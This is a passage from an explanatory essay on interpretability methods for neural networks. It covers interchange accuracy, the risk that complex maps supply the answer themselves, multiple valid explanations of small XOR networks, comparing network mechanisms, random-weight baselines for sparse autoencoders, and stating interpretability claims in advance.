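| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 19 | no |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 | yes |

The interchange accuracy is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Both failures are off by one word, so the network seems to count, but less exactly than the rule.

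The choice of swaps affects the score. If the researcher had also swapped between sentences of equal length, three of the nine swaps would have matched even if U did nothing, so *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* counts only input pairs where the swap changes the output.

A network can also answer every ordinary input correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs. It is right on all four possible inputs, but its interchange accuracy is 81.25 per cent because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong result. Further training on swapped runs raised this to 100 per cent without changing the four ordinary answers, so the network then matched the algorithm internally as well as in its answers.

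### Maps that supply the answer

In the copying example, the map was as simple as possible, since one unit stood for one variable. Real networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers allow the map to recombine activations first. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss this for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: both contain matching objects, or neither does. The natural algorithm has three steps:

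- B1 is 1 if the objects in the first pair match, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if the objects in the second pair match, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2.

In a network trained on this task, Geiger and other colleagues had found no group of units that corresponded to B1 or B2. They did find a match after rotating the activations, much as a rotation can separate "wheel" and "fur" when units mix the two. They found the rotation by training it while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

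Allowing more complicated maps has a drawback, which a second circuit in the same paper illustrates. This circuit computes whether the first pair matches and stores the result as D1. It separately computes the final answer, D2, in one step from all four objects and outputs it. Like unit P in the toy translator, D1 has no effect on the output. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches.

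A map can still recover B2, because the answer is "yes" exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. The map takes D1 as B1 and sets B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D1 is 1 and D2 is 0 ("no"). If a researcher changes B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 0, the algorithm predicts "yes". Translating these values back into the circuit sets D1 to 0 and D2 to 1, so the circuit also outputs "yes". The prediction succeeds because the translation overwrote D2, which holds the answer.

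Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is almost always possible. If there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- One could number the possible inputs in a list, as with sentences or digital pictures.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
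- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, each layer's activations identify the input, so an unlimited map, which can in effect be a giant lookup table, can compute from them what the value of any variable should be. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. Under the third condition, such activations exist.

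The conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, untrained Transformers almost certainly meet the second condition. It's less clear that every vision network meets it. A convolutional layer replaces negative sums with zero, so two pictures that differ only where the sums are negative produce the same activation map.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

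A theorem that such a map exists doesn't establish that a researcher could find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The simplest used single units, the next allowed rotations and similar linear maps, and the most complex were neural networks that can run in both directions.

On the task with two pairs, linear maps reproduced a pattern from earlier work. Interchange accuracy was high in the first layers of the trained network and fell substantially in the third, as if B1 and B2 had disappeared by then. With the more complex maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. More worryingly, these maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50.

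The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a complex map, interchange accuracy was 100 per cent on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The two smallest models didn't learn the task even with full training, and a complex map could match the algorithm to them too.

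These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They suggest that a complex map can itself learn the task and use the network mainly to store the input. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had exposed the same weakness in probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction was supposed to overcome it by intervening on the network.

Some matches were harder to find than others. A third algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from there. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the map was too small. More importantly, the maps for the language models worked on new sentences only when the names in them had appeared in the map's training.

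### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

The problem is older than deep learning. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if the standards are loose enough. They agree that, with no limit on the map, a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, in the minimal sense that someone with the map could control the network through the algorithm's variables.

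But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. They argue that perfect control would be hard to improve on if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we have seen only a sample of what a network does, and we want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the three-step algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, once she can tell up from down. If she can't, she was probably using a narrower method.

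The new-names experiment is a test of this kind, and the complex maps failed it. The theorem guarantees that certain maps exist. Reversible networks failed to learn them for only one of the three algorithms on the pairs task, and learning succeeded on the language models. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that reversible networks couldn't learn these maps.

The reply keeps explanation possible by giving "implements" a very weak meaning. If we accept it, perfect interchange accuracy under an unlimited map is almost no evidence of how a network works, so the evidence has to come from new inputs. Testing on randomly held-out sentences isn't enough, because the complex maps passed that test. The new inputs have to differ in ways that shouldn't matter if the rule is right, such as the particular names or the subject of a text.

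Making a rule more general can also make it match the network less exactly. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different shapes, which it treats as matching. An algorithm with a special clause for that pair matches the network perfectly, while the plain three-step algorithm doesn't. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the plain version may still explain more, since it lets us say that the network mistook two shapes for the same one. That is reasonable for a single exception. But translation has thousands of exceptions, and if we called them all mistakes, no evidence could count against the rule.

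### The case for linear maps

Restricting maps to linear ones solves most of this problem, because a rotation can't store a lookup table. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress, as a useful measure should. Linear maps also suit networks because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive.

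Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn some of the task. Some networks also store information nonlinearly. According to Geiger and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of the activations recorded the symbol while their size recorded its position. Shi and colleagues' four-unit copier had to do something similar. A linear map can miss the mechanism in such networks. Geiger and colleagues know of no comparable example in a large language model, where the known exceptions need several dimensions but are still linear.

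A linear map is therefore good evidence if it works on a trained network, fails on an untrained one, and still works on new kinds of input. If it fails on the trained network, that shows only that the variable isn't stored linearly in that place.

Many interventions in translation networks don't depend on this choice. When Dumas and colleagues copied the activations for "book" from one prompt to another, they copied all of them at that position, so no trained map could have supplied the answer. Bau and colleagues set the tense with a single unit. Such experiments avoid Sutter and colleagues' objection, though copying all the activations locates the concept less precisely.

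### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even with simple maps, a network may match several rules. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

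One reason for the ambiguity is that somebody has to decide which activations count as 1. In this invented example, a unit is moderately active when one input is 1 and strongly active when both are:

| A | B | Activation | 1 if above 0.2 | 1 if above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. Swaps can help test which reading is right. If it is OR, replacing 0.4 with 1 should never change the output.

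Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85. Each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

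Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of matches from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one match by the first method, and under 2 per cent did by the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know the rule. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, even though the rule is the same. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A translation network has to handle millions of sentences, and a wrong rule should fail on some of them. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

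But real networks have far more parts. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Żukowska and colleagues likewise found overlapping circuits for the same category in a vision Transformer.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. If two rules predict the same outputs and the same results of every intervention, a person can use either. But if one method of computing XOR passes the test and nobody has tried the other, we can't conclude that the network uses the first.

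### Comparing networks without naming the rule

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose to avoid part of this problem by testing whether two networks follow the same procedure without specifying what the procedure is.

They start by making variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task. The variants should therefore follow the same procedure as the original. Then they measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's. If network A is reliably more similar to its own variants than to network B, the two probably work differently. The score is

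congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds. Each round makes two comparisons, one from A's side and one from B's, and s counts how often a network's own variant is at least as close as the other network. If A and B share a procedure, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If a network's own variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six Transformers by hand that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 variants of each. Networks that use the same procedure had high similarity scores. Networks that sort in different ways scored 0.43 with one another on average, and sorting networks scored 0.01 with counting networks, so the method also detects partial similarity.

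They then tried it on language models that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

If this holds up, a researcher could work out a rule in a small translation network and check whether a large one shares it. Somebody still has to find the circuit before running the test, so that the variants preserve it, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many candidate circuits. The test also measures similarity linearly, and two networks could share a procedure that no person can put into words.

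### Sparse autoencoders on random Transformers

Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks suggest a simple safeguard, which is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and report both scores. Suppose a yes-or-no rule reaches an interchange accuracy of 97 per cent on a trained network and 82 per cent on an untrained one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so 32 of the 47 points above chance could be reached without training the network.

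Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For comparison, they took the same models before training, and also replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same average and spread. They trained new autoencoders on the activations of every version. (The experiment that Shi and colleagues cite did the reverse, leaving the autoencoder close to random and the network trained.)

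A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder after reading texts that activated them. To score each description, the researchers marked words in other texts and had a language model use the description to judge which marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores were near chance.

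A Transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "car". The description "the word 'car'" is correct and easy to check, so it scores well. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words,

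H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word w. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "car" has H = 0, and one equally active on "car", "bus", "van" and "truck" has H = 2. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random baseline and some measure of how abstract the features are. They cite an experiment on chess games in which autoencoders did find much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their own result shows that a good average score for descriptions can't establish that training produced the features, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

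### What a claim should state in advance

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute. Most of the failures above come from choosing things such as the map, the inputs or the rival rules after seeing the results. A researcher can prevent this by writing down those choices beforehand.

Take the length counter in the English-French network of 2016, which nobody has tested with swaps. A claim about it might specify four things before anyone runs the experiment:

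| | Hypothetical claim |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | The encoder stores the number of English words, and the decoder aims for about 1.15 times as many French ones |
| Inputs | Fit a linear map on news sentences of 5 to 30 words, then test it on film subtitles and on sentences of 31 to 50 words |
| Control | Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, and make changes of the same size in random directions in the trained one |
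| Prediction | Pasting the length of a 12-word sentence into an 8-word one adds about 4.6 French words on average |

The last figure is 1.15 × (12 − 8). The researcher should also say how far off the result can be. They might decide that the rule is refuted if the average increase is less than two words, or if changes in random directions produce an equally large increase.

The prediction is most useful if a rival rule implies a different result. The decoder might instead keep track of which parts of the English sentence it has already translated, and stop when none are left. Under that rule, the stored length could still correlate with the length of the translation, but pasting in a different stored length should add hardly any words.
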